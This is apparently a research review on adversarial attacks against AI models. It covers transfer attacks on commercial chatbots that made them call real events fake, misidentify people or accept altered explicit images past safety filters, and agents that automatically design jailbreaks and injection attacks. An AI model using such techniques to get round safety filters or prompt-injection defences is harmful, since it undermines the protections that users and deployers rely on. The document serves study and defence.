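Moving an object slightly can cause a large change by the max norm. If a picture shifts sideways by one pixel, a pixel on the border between a black area and a white one changes by the full 255 levels, about 32 times the CIFAR-10 budget. A slight rotation has a similar effect along every edge. A sticker on an object changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest unchanged. All of these attacks exceed the usual budget, although a person could still easily recognise the object. The leaderboard scores therefore don't show whether a defence works against them.

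Robustness does carry over to some attacks that a network was not trained against. Wang and colleagues trained their billion-parameter network only against perturbations limited by the max norm. It also beat earlier networks trained that way by 14.2 points when the attacker's limit was on Euclidean distance, and by 12.9 points when the limit was on the summed change.

But adversarial training sometimes makes a network worse at handling changes that no attacker has chosen. Croce and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with three adversarially trained ones on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74.4 percent right, and the others got 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 percent. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, but fog is an exception, and a serious one for networks meant for use in cars.

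### Commercial models that read images

Chatbots that accept images are now far more widely used than the classifiers on any leaderboard. For *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, published in May 2026, four researchers at ETH Zurich tested six commercial models current that spring. They had no access to the models' internals, so they made their adversarial images on publicly available versions of CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, and relied on the attacks transferring to the commercial models. They used an old, simple technique so that the results would show the least an attacker could achieve.

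In one test, they altered photographs of eight well-documented historical events so that CLIP associated them with the words "fake news", then asked each commercial model five times whether the event was real. In another, they altered photographs of ten famous people so that each resembled each of the other nine according to CLIP, which gave 90 images. Both tests used a budget of 8/255. The table gives the attack's success rates.

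| Model | Called a real event fake | Failed to recognise the person | Named the person the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Gemini (two versions) | 100% | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | declined to identify people | declined to identify people |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declined to identify people | declined to identify people |

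Refusing to identify people protected GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 only some of the time in this test. Given an altered screenshot of a newspaper article about an actor's death, both models named the wrong celebrity every time, even though the article gave the actor's name.

Some of the other errors could do serious harm. The researchers took a photograph of an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects and altered it to resemble a prenatal supplement. Five of the models labelled the medicine safe in pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it. In a test of safety filters, three image generators refused every request to make cartoon versions of ten explicit pictures, but accepted 70 to 100 percent of the requests after the researchers altered the pictures.

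The attack has limits. Attacking the medicine picture took a budget of 32/255, four times the usual 8/255, because the models could read the name on the box. At 4/255, the attack almost never made a model name the chosen person. Even at 8/255, an attentive viewer can sometimes see the alteration. Several models, given the original and altered pictures together, could pick out the altered one but still identified the people in them as different. The researchers also picked the pictures by hand, and eight historical photographs are a small sample. But a real attacker can test many versions in private and use only the one that works, so the averages may understate the danger.

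Leaderboard tests of adversarially trained classifiers give the attacker full knowledge of the network, while the ETH group's attacks had to transfer to models the group could not inspect. Adversarial training works best against attacks transferred from normally trained networks. In Mądry's experiments, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 86.0 percent of images correctly when the attack came from a normally trained copy, compared with 87.3 percent on unaltered images. Attacks from another adversarially trained copy were more effective, reducing its accuracy to 64.2 percent.

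Classifying ten kinds of small picture is much easier than answering any question about any photograph, so a chatbot may not benefit as much. The ETH group doubts that adversarial training would be practical for chatbots, arguing that it scales poorly to larger models, protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Wang and colleagues' billion-parameter network weakens the first objection, but it only classifies images, and most commercial chatbots have to do far more.

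## Will attack and defence keep advancing in small steps while deep learning dominates?

Attack and defence will probably keep advancing in small steps for at least the next few years. Defences have improved slowly, attackers have found ways round most of them, and neither side has a result that would end the contest. Deep learning may not be the reason, since other kinds of model are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and a successor to deep learning might be too.

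### The argument and its supporters

Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave the argument its classic form. Lohn described "a rapidly evolving cat-and-mouse game" that the defenders seemed to be losing. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The weakness comes from the way models learn, so a patch for one flaw leaves others.
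2. Finding a new attack costs less than retraining a model to resist it.
3. Defences still raise the attacker's costs.
4. Neither side can therefore win outright until the method changes.

Lohn states the premises but is more careful about the conclusion. Lohn thinks it was hard to tell whether attackers or defenders had the advantage until the field settled on particular methods of attack and defence. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, suggest the radio and radar contest of the Second World War as a precedent.

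The pattern Lohn described is still widely accepted. NIST, the US standards institute, told developers in 2024 that they had "no foolproof defense". NIST (2025) adds that developers mostly adopt protections because they appear to work in practice, so new attacks may defeat many of them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that another decade of research may produce no meaningful progress.

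People disagree about why attack and defence advance in small steps. In a 2019 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Marcus Comiter called the attacks "inherent in the heart of the AI algorithms", though he allowed that researchers might one day find a technical fix. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with a testing tool, blames the way researchers evaluate defences. Rando and colleagues put much of the blame on badly defined problems. If evaluation or problem definitions are the cause, researchers could improve them without replacing deep learning.

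### Why a patch leaves other flaws

When programmers find a bug in ordinary software, they can correct the faulty lines and send every user the new version. Lohn thinks the weaknesses of machine-learning models are more like flaws in computer hardware, which are hard to fix. A neural network has no faulty line to correct, because its behaviour depends on all its parameters together. A company can retrain a network and send it out as a file, which it can't do with a chip, but the new network will usually have adversarial examples of its own.

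A developer can fix a particular flaw in a model, but the fix doesn't show that the model has no others. In a case described in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021), researchers at the security firm Skylight found that the machine learning model in Cylance's antivirus product strongly associated certain sequences of characters with harmless files. When they added such sequences to 384 malicious files, the product classified 84 percent of them as harmless. Cylance disputed that the flaw was as general as Skylight claimed, and said it fixed the problem soon after hearing of it.

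Retraining can also create new flaws. Hoffman quotes Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, who compared existing defences to a game of whack-a-mole because they close some vulnerabilities and leave others open. Hoffman also cites Colbaugh and Glass, who argue that a system that keeps adapting to its opponents becomes "robust yet fragile". It handles familiar attacks well but develops hidden ways to fail that a new kind of attack can trigger. If Colbaugh and Glass are right, combining several models doesn't solve the problem.

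Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a study of the law of war, attributes machine learning's vulnerability to adversarial attacks to its dependence on data, which is also the source of its strength. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' finding that networks learn fragile patterns because those patterns help them classify ordinary images.

The premise therefore describes current methods accurately. Hoffman raises the stronger possibility that no defence will ever resist every attack, but thinks it is too early to say. Human vision suggests that a system can at least be much more robust than today's networks.

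### What each side pays

Lohn's team tested how little effort an attack could take. Before the attack, a common image classifier labelled a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown, a "castle" with 85.8 percent confidence. Afterwards, it labelled the building a "triceratops" with 99.9 percent confidence. The team made many versions of the attack in one afternoon. None needed more than 20 lines of code, and each ran in about a second. Adversarial training, by contrast, takes far more computation than even ordinary training.

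The comparison favours the attacker, because Lohn's team had an exact copy of the model. An attacker without one has to build a substitute or learn by trial and error. A physical attack can also be harder to update than the model it targets. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, makes this point about clothes with patterns meant to confuse cameras. Even if a pattern works today, a new version of the recognition software may defeat it. The wearer may not know that the clothes have stopped working, and has to buy new ones to replace them.

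Defences can raise an attacker's costs without stopping every attack. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Hoffman cites an example from Sven Krasser, chief scientist of the security company CrowdStrike. Even if a detector catches 99 percent of attempts, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a better than 99 percent chance of getting through at least once.

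The same formula shows that a partial defence is worthwhile mainly when the system limits the number of attempts. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, 11.1 percent of submissions worked against one undefended model, and 0.4 percent worked when the MELON defence protected it. If those figures applied to every attempt, an attacker would need about 6 tries for an even chance of success without the defence, and about 173 with it. A program can easily make 173 tries. But if the system blocked the attacker after ten, the chance of success would be 69 percent without the defence and 4 percent with it.

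Keeping secret whether a model is defended can also make attacks harder. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine transfer attacks in a study of 181 image classifiers. The attacks worked better when the attacker's substitute model and the target were both defended or both undefended.

Wrongly assuming that a target has a defence weakens an attack much more than wrongly assuming that it has none. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, attacks made on undefended substitutes lowered accuracy by about 49 percentage points more than attacks made on the best defended substitute. Against defended models, even the least effective defended substitute worked better than the undefended ones, but only by about 5 points. On ImageNet the two differences were about 25 and 2 points.

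Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a company can gain security by not revealing whether it has defended a model. They also found that earlier tests, which developed their attacks using only undefended substitute models, could understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.73. But the benefit ends if the secret gets out, and secrecy makes outside testing harder.

Lohn's claim about costs holds best for an attacker who has a copy of the model or can make unlimited attempts without being noticed. It is weaker when each failure costs the attacker money or reveals them. A defender can therefore improve their position by limiting the attacker's attempts, even if the model remains fragile.

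### Why states might break in early

A government may not want to wait for its opponent's next move. Hoffman argues that if states come to protect their computer networks with machine learning, both attackers and defenders would have reasons to break into each other's systems before a conflict.

An attacker needs to know how the model works. Testing it with repeated queries might alert the defender, and a well-protected military system may not accept outside queries at all. Stealing the training data or corrupting the model during development could be more reliable. A company that supplies models to many organisations would be an especially attractive target, because a single backdoor could spread to all of them.

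A defender can't prepare a model for every possible attack, so it helps to know which ones the opponent has ready. Breaking into the opponent's network may be the surest way to find out. The defender could then retrain the model against those attacks, or block them by ordinary means, such as patching the software flaw the attacker planned to use.

The victim of an intrusion can't easily tell whether the intruder wanted to protect its own systems or prepare an attack. A government that finds an intrusion during a crisis may assume an attack is coming and strike first. It may also rush to use an attack it has prepared, because the next update to the opponent's model could make that attack useless.

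Hoffman presents this as a worst case rather than a prediction, and assumes that states will come to rely on machine learning for cyber defence. By the same reasoning, better models might not end the contest. If a finished model became very hard to fool, attackers would have more reason to sabotage it during development. Robustness would still help the defender, but some attacks would shift to the supply chain.

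### Would another kind of model do better?

Lohn's argument does not depend on deep learning. In the primer, Lohn counts anything from a neural network to a list of yes-or-no questions as a model, and maintains that all machine-learning models can be attacked in some way. The history of the field supports this, since the earliest targets included spam filters and PDF detectors, some of which were simple linear models.

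A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a pixel is brighter than 0.50. A tiny change in that pixel, from 0.49 to 0.51, can therefore send the image down a different branch. The tree's output is flat between thresholds, so a gradient attack has no slope to follow. But this is only gradient masking, because an attacker who has the tree can read the thresholds directly, and one who doesn't can experiment with inputs or train a substitute.

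A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives a new image the label of the one most like it. It seems very different from a weighted sum, but the two are closely related. Suppose the classifier has stored one cat, $a$, and one dog, $b$. It labels an image $x$ "cat" if $x$ is closer to $a$, which means that this quantity is positive:

$$\|x-b\|^2 - \|x-a\|^2 = 2\,(a-b)\cdot x + \|b\|^2 - \|a\|^2$$

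The squares of $x$ cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the pixels. An attacker who can change every pixel by $\varepsilon$ can therefore lower this sum by $2\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute pixel differences between the two stored pictures.

If the stored cat and dog are small colour images with 3,072 values each, and they differ by 0.2 per value on average, the differences sum to about 614. If the new image has a squared distance of 100 from the cat and 120 from the dog, the attacker has to close a gap of 20. That takes an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.016, or roughly four brightness levels per value. With many stored pictures, the attacker has to bring the image closer to one of the dogs than to any of the cats, which may take a larger change. The small changes still add up, as they did in the bus example.

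Lohn notes that models with few inputs are often more robust, because an attacker has fewer things to change. A model that approves loans using six numbers gives an attacker much less to change than one that processes photographs. But a model that processes photographs needs many inputs, whatever method it uses.

These examples show that abandoning neural networks would not be enough to make a system robust. The new method would also have to avoid relying on patterns that are useful on ordinary data but easy for an attacker to reverse. The examples don't rule out a successor to deep learning that does this.

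Formal verification is one possible way to end the alternation between attack and defence. A verifier tries to prove a precise statement about a model. Certified defences already do this for statements such as "no change of less than 8/255 per pixel alters this label". Methods that need less computation would make such proofs more practical, but deciding what to prove is harder. Nobody has a mathematical definition of everything that looks like a stop sign, so a verifier can't prove that a car will recognise every one.

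A hybrid system combines a learned model with ordinary rules. Lohn describes a car that is programmed never to cross a blind intersection at high speed, however it classifies a road sign. An attacker who fools only the sign classifier can't make the car break that rule. But if the car uses another neural network to recognise blind intersections, the attacker can try to fool that network too. Rules help most when they depend on something the attacker can't influence. An agent that fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text follows the same principle.

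### Cryptography and spam filtering

Cryptography had a similar cycle of attack and defence but has largely ended it. People once judged a cipher by whether anyone had broken it. Modern cryptographers define what an attacker may see and do, and what counts as a break. They can then prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions, which often include the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. NIST points out that widely used machine-learning methods have no comparable proofs. Researchers have begun to prove limits on how well some common protections for machine learning can work.

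Cryptography also reverses the attacker's advantage in computation. Every extra bit in a well-designed secret key doubles the number of keys that an attacker may have to try, while the user's work hardly increases. A key of 128 bits has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about ten billion billion years. Adversarial training gives the defender no such advantage. Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that the defender would need an impossible amount of computation just to match human performance on small pictures.

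Precise definitions alone haven't solved the problem. Robustness to a small change in every pixel is as clear a goal as any in cryptography, and researchers have worked on it for more than a decade. Rando and colleagues call it a "toy" problem but consider it largely unsolved. Designers of image classifiers also have to work with the pictures people take, whereas cryptographers can choose mathematical problems that suit their purposes.

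Hoffman reports two views of how far behind the field is. Bruce Schneier compared the security of machine learning to cryptography in the 1990s, when attackers regularly broke new techniques soon after publication. In a 2019 talk, Nicholas Carlini compared it to cryptography in the 1920s instead, because the field didn't yet have the right ways to measure progress. AutoAttack and RobustBench have since provided a common test for image classifiers, but it doesn't work for every defence.

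The contest between spammers and spam filters has never ended. A speaker at a 2018 workshop, whose remarks appear in the National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019), reported that attackers commonly used AI to write emails that would get past companies' filters. Dalvi and colleagues had modelled the contest as a game with no stable end about 14 years earlier. Email remains usable because a filter can be useful even if it misses some messages, and most missed messages do little harm. The same number of mistakes may be unacceptable in a weapon or a medical system.

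Image and language models are more like spam filters than ciphers, because they have to interpret whatever people send them and no one has a complete definition of the right answer. If that is why attack and defence keep alternating, the pattern could continue even after deep learning is no longer dominant.

### Harder problems to define and test

Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made this worse. A computer can check whether an attack made an image classifier give the wrong label. Success against a chatbot may depend on whether its answer is "harmful", and people disagree about what that means. Chatbot attackers can also write anything, whereas image attackers usually have to keep their changes to the image within a fixed limit.

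Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and this judge can make mistakes. It may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. An attack may also fool the judge as well as the model being tested. A defence can get a perfect score by using the same judge as its own filter, because it would block every answer that the judge labels harmful, even though it would still let through the harmful answers that the judge misses.

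Companies also update their models without announcing every change. If an attack stops working, outside researchers may not know whether the company trained a more robust model, added a filter or just blocked that prompt. They can't reliably compare their results with earlier ones or build on them.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge some opposing views. The problems may look messier because researchers are finally working on real systems. Stopping a model from ever producing certain content may be simpler in principle than classifying every image correctly. A defence that usually works might be good enough in practice. They recommend that researchers who want to understand the problem study small, precisely defined parts of it. Papers about immediate dangers can be useful without such precision, but they should make clear that this is their purpose.

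Their argument also supports the prediction of slow progress, but for a different reason. If researchers can't agree on what counts as a successful attack, they may have trouble recognising an improvement.

### Do researchers prefer to attack?

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, blames the incentives. Zhang collected the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, and classified 644 as attacks and 518 as defences. The imbalance was greatest at security conferences, which had 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers. AI conferences had 332 and 297, although computer vision conferences had far more attack papers than defence papers.

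Attacks are easier to publish than defences because an attack paper only has to show that one system fails, while readers expect a defence to withstand every attack, work on many models and keep the system useful. Universities can also demonstrate a weakness more easily than they can build and maintain a protected product, and companies may keep their defences secret.

The counts are weak evidence for this explanation because the totals depend heavily on which topics the reviews cover. One review, about black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, about certified defences, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Zhang acknowledges that citations in reviews do not directly measure everything researchers publish.

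Researchers have published many defences for image classifiers, but even those with public code are often hard to run. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of papers for defences against adversarial examples. An automatic filter found 1,652 candidates, which they narrowed to 211 distinct defences with public code. They could run the code for only 46 of the papers. Most of the rest failed for reasons such as outdated software or missing instructions.

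Zhang partly accepts a similar objection, that the field needs better engineering more than it needs more papers. Rewarding working code, maintenance and honest tests would probably help, but defenders would still be at a disadvantage because they have to stop every attack.

### AI agents that find attacks

AI agents have begun to automate part of the work of designing adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues thought impossible in 2020. *AutoAdvExBench* gave agents 75 defences of image classifiers to attack, 51 using code from real research projects and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent succeeded against a defence if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half of its normal level.

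The best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It beat 11 of the 51 real defences, or 21 percent, and 13 of the 24 exercises. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 18 of the exercises but no more than 9 of the real defences. Messy code caused much of the difficulty. No agent beat any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that it didn't have.

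Language model fees ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. Even at the highest price, the best agent's 11 successes would have cost less than $18 each, not counting the computer that ran the attacks. The models date from early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that agents could improve the attack methods themselves. The researchers gave agents more than 30 published methods and had them propose, test and revise new ones. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, the best new method succeeded on 80 percent of 40 test requests, compared with 48 percent for the best published method. Against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, the model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate was 100 percent, compared with 82 percent for the best earlier automated method. Both tests gave the attacker full access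 to the model.

Most of the gains came from combining and tuning existing ideas, and the agents did much worse without the collection of earlier methods. The agents automated small steps, which broadly fits the argument that progress is incremental, but those steps can now come faster. Agents are making similar progress on privacy attacks. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) describes agents that found better ways to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

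Attackers benefit from persistence as well as from inventing new attacks. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded in at most 1 percent of cases when only the first round counted, and in 7.9 to 16.8 percent when they had 15 rounds. They could learn from earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each time, so a defender that remembered earlier attempts might do better.

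Defenders can use the same tools. *Claudini* recommends testing every new defence with an automated search of this kind before anyone trusts it, and *Auto-ART* offers software that developers can run each time they change a model. Such tools could prevent many false claims like those common in the field's history. Simple defences can help too. In six of the scenarios that Jain and colleagues studied, adding one paragraph of instructions about where information came from cut successful attacks from 110 to 70 out of 270, though it helped more on some tasks than others.

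Attackers still have an advantage when both sides automate. Automation makes flaws easier for both sides to find, but only the defender has to fix them. An attacking agent can also tell whether it has succeeded, because the model either makes the mistake or doesn't, whereas a defending agent's results are only as good as the attacks in its test. If it optimises against a fixed set of attacks, it may learn to defeat the test, as earlier designers did by accident when they masked gradients. The defending agent therefore needs an attacker that keeps improving alongside it, and each round may require more training.

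## How does causing any error differ from causing a chosen one?

Causing any error is easier than causing a chosen one. Attackers who have a copy of the model can usually do both. Attackers without a copy have often been able to make most models err but have rarely controlled which error they make, although the best methods of 2026 have narrowed the gap.

### The two objectives

An untargeted attacker raises the loss on the true label $y$, while a targeted attacker lowers it on a chosen wrong label $t$:

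$$\text{any error: } \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \qquad\qquad \text{chosen error: } \min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} J(\theta, x+\delta, t)$$

Causing any error (an untargeted attack) is never harder than causing a chosen one (a targeted attack), because every targeted success is also an untargeted success. A perturbation that makes a model label a cat "dog", for example, achieves both. If the model has 1,000 labels, an untargeted attack can also succeed with any of the 998 other wrong labels. With only two labels, the two attacks are the same, because a spam filter can misclassify a spam message only as legitimate.

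This argument is about which perturbations exist, but a particular search may miss them. An attacker who follows the gradient of the true label's loss can get stuck where aiming for one wrong label would have worked. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the term "hardness inversion" for a defence that seems to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. Their examples include a paper that reported higher accuracy against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones. The untargeted attacker could have copied the targeted attack, so the test must have been incomplete.

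### How far away each error is

A small linear classifier shows how much the choice of label can matter. Suppose it gives an image a score of 5 for label A, which is correct, 4 for B and 1 for C. Each score is a weighted sum of the pixels. The gap between two scores is then also a weighted sum, and its weights are the differences between the two labels' weights. Suppose these differences have a Euclidean length (norm) of 10 for every pair of labels. Moving the image a distance $d$ in the best direction then changes the gap by $10d$, so the distance to the boundary between $y$ and another label $t$ is

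$$d_t = \frac{s_y - s_t}{\lVert w_y - w_t \rVert_2}$$

Here $s$ stands for a label's score and $w$ for its list of weights. The boundary with B is $(5-4)/10 = 0.1$ away, and the boundary with C is $(5-1)/10 = 0.4$ away. An attacker who can move the input by at most 0.2 can get the label B but not C.

To get the label C, the attacker must make C score higher than B as well as A, so reaching the boundary between A and C isn't quite enough. With these weights, the shortest perturbation that succeeds has a length of about 0.42. If the attacker instead heads straight for the boundary between A and C, the label changes to B at a distance of 0.2 and becomes C only at 0.6. An attack in this direction that falls short of C will probably still cause an error by producing the label B.

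In a deep network the boundaries are curved, so the formula is only approximate. DeepFool, which NIST lists as an untargeted attack, uses a linear approximation of the network to look for a nearby boundary.

### Errors transfer better than labels

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, were the first to compare the two goals on large image classifiers. They took 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly, and for each one chose a wrong label far in meaning from the true label. They then made adversarial examples on one network and tried them on the other four.

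The other networks misclassified the untargeted examples 61 to 95 percent of the time. The targeted examples always produced the chosen label on the network they were made for, but only 0 to 4 percent of the time on other networks. Larger perturbations hardly helped. Random noise of about the same size left the networks 67 to 86 percent accurate and never produced a chosen label.

Liu and colleagues got much better results by attacking four networks at once and testing the examples on a fifth. The untargeted examples fooled the fifth network 94 to 100 percent of the time, while the targeted ones produced the chosen label 11 to 46 percent of the time. The targeted attack also used larger perturbations, so these figures understate its disadvantage.

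To see why, the researchers examined a flat slice through the space of images around a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis followed the gradient of a network called VGG-16, and the other ran in a random direction. The regions that each of the five networks labelled correctly had similar outlines, so an image that left one network's region had usually left the others' too. Further out, the networks disagreed about the label. Each network gave at most 21 of its 1,000 labels across the whole slice, so most labels an attacker might want did not appear there.

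The picture fits the transfer results, though one photograph can't prove a general rule. It also complicates Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that examples transfer because models learn similar weights. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that different networks' gradients were nearly at right angles. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) also explains transfer by the position of the two models' boundaries, and argues that nothing else matters. This is nearly true by definition, since a model's boundaries determine all its labels, and it doesn't help an attacker find an unseen model's boundaries.

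### What has changed since 2016

Targeted attacks have improved a great deal. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common conditions. The table shows five attacks that they ran in both untargeted and targeted forms. They made the adversarial examples on a standard ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, then tried them on Swin, a vision transformer, and on an adversarially trained network.

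| Attack | Swin: any error | Swin: chosen label | Adversarially trained: any error | Adversarially trained: chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM | 77.5% | 14.5% | 49.0% | 0.0% |
| DeCoWA | 75.6% | 31.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% |
| BSR | 84.7% | 29.2% | 44.8% | 0.0% |
| L2T | 86.4% | 84.3% | 48.6% | 0.2% |
| OPS | 96.3% | 24.8% | 60.9% | 45.2% |

All five attacks transform the image or the model while computing the gradient, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on the quirks of one network. L2T, which learns the best combination of transformations as it runs, almost closed the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks on Swin. But the targeted attacks took 300 steps and the untargeted ones only 10, so choosing the label still required far more computation.

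The untargeted scores against the adversarially trained network overstate how well the attacks work. Even a basic attack that transfers poorly scored 39.7 percent. The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, including those the network would have given without an attack, so ordinary mistakes probably account for much of that score. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids this problem by also reporting results for only the images that the model originally classified correctly. Ordinary mistakes rarely inflate a targeted score, because a model is unlikely to pick the attacker's chosen label by accident.

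Results also depend heavily on the method and the budget. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports that its untargeted attack, made on a ResNet-50, succeeded 89.9 percent of the time on average. In *The Scissors Effect* (2026), an older attack with randomly chosen labels transferred 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the time from a standard ResNet-50 and 2.7 to 5.2 percent of the time from an adversarially trained network. *Shared Vulnerabilities* found that most targeted attacks with a budget of 4/255 had almost no success.

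An attacker who can query the target model doesn't have to rely on transfer, but causing a chosen error is still harder than causing any error. *BlackboxBench* (2023) found that targeted query-based attacks needed more queries and succeeded less often than untargeted ones. Among transfer attacks, it found that adjusting the substitute model greatly narrowed the gap.

Commercial systems show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues sent their targeted examples to Clarifai, an image-labelling service whose model and training data they knew nothing about. Of the examples made on several networks, 76 percent got labels unrelated to the picture, but only 18 percent got labels close to the chosen one. The researchers judged these matches themselves. Ten years later, the ETH Zurich group's altered portraits stopped chatbots from recognising a celebrity far more often than they made the chatbots give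 the chosen name.

Newer attacks try to make a chatbot describe one picture as if it were another. In May 2026, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reported success rates of only 3.3 to 15 percent when the match had to be very close (a similarity score of at least 0.9). In October, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reported an average of 66.7 percent on five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The strongest earlier attack averaged 45.2 percent on the same models.

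The October figure must reflect a looser standard, because the average similarity was 54.2 percent, too low for two thirds of the attempts to have scored 0.9 or more. Attackers can now often push a commercial model towards a chosen description, but they still have trouble getting a close match.

### How the standard classifications use the terms

"Targeted" has an older meaning that can confuse readers. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks by whether the attacker influences training, what kind of harm results, and how specific the attack is. It calls an attack "targeted" if it concerns a particular input or a small set of inputs, and "indiscriminate" if it has a broader aim, such as getting any malicious message past a filter.

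Barreno and colleagues mainly studied systems with two labels, such as "normal" and "intrusion". An attacker can't choose among wrong labels in such a system, but can choose which input the system gets wrong. A spammer's attack is therefore targeted in Barreno's sense if it has to get one particular message through, but not if any of several messages would do. In research on image classifiers, "targeted" usually means that the attacker chooses which wrong label the model gives. An attack that makes a model mislabel one particular photograph, with any wrong label, is targeted in the older sense and untargeted in the newer one.

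Barreno and colleagues also separated integrity from availability. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system. In the 2006 paper, an availability attack causes so many errors, both missed attacks and false alarms, that the system becomes effectively unusable. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) emphasises false alarms that block legitimate activity. In one example, a merchant wants a competitor's customers blocked as intruders. According to the paper, users who notice a system failing may abandon it, but failures nobody notices can be even more dangerous.

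NIST instead distinguishes integrity violations from availability breakdowns. An integrity violation makes a system perform badly and produce predictions that suit the attacker, while an availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. NIST classes adversarial examples as integrity violations, whether or not the attacker chooses the label. But if an untargeted attack causes so many errors that operators switch the system off, it has also made the system unavailable.

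Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they want. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match wants the copyright filter to give any answer except "match". A thief unlocking a stolen phone with face recognition needs the phone to identify the thief's face as the owner's. An intruder who has to look like any one of the people allowed into a building falls between these cases. An attack is easier when the attacker can accept more wrong answers.

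The streaming example also shows that an untargeted attack can have a precisely chosen effect. The pirate doesn't care which wrong label the filter gives the video, because every wrong label leads to the same result. Whether an attacker has chosen the outcome therefore depends on what the system does with the label.

### What "unpredictable" can mean

An attack may be unpredictable to the person who runs the system or to the attacker, or it may be unpredictable because the system itself behaves randomly. It can be unpredictable in one of these ways but not another.

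A deployer usually can't tell which inputs will fail or what the model will output when they do. Gilmer and colleagues point out that learned models can fail in ways that people and ordinary software have not, and that such models may still score well on held-out test data. They cite work by Rosenfeld in which moving one object around in the background of a picture sometimes made a detector miss or mislabel other objects. From a measured robust accuracy of 70 percent, a deployer can expect many errors under that attack but can't tell in advance which inputs will cause them.

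An attacker who will accept any error can still predict which one will occur if they have an exact copy of the model. They can run the example on the copy and see the wrong label before using the example in the attack.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, writes that an attacker who has no copy of the target model and trains a separate one "relies somewhat on luck" for the examples to transfer. Still, when two of Liu and colleagues' networks both misclassified an untargeted example made on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label 13 to 40 percent of the time. If they had picked independently and evenly from the 999 wrong labels, they would have agreed about 0.1 percent of the time.

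An attacker could therefore sometimes predict an unseen model's error by checking which labels several other models give the same input. Researchers have often not measured how well this works. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) notes that many papers report whether untargeted examples transfer without examining which wrong labels they produce.

A trained network with fixed parameters and no random steps gives the same answer every time it receives exactly the same input, so neither kind of ignorance makes the model random. An adversarial example that works once on such a network may surprise the deployer, but it will keep working until someone changes the network or the way it processes the input.

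In the physical world, a camera never records exactly the same picture twice, and small differences can change a network's answer. When Liu and colleagues gradually enlarged a perturbation made on VGG-16, ResNet-152's answer changed from right to wrong, then back to right, and switched again before it stayed wrong. A fixed network can therefore seem erratic when the light or the viewing angle changes slightly.

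Some systems involve chance. A defence may resize each image at random, and a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose an adversarial example fools a randomised classifier on 70 percent of its random draws. The attacker can't know whether the next attempt will succeed, but can expect about 70 of the next 100 to succeed and plan around that.

### From a wrong label to a wrong action

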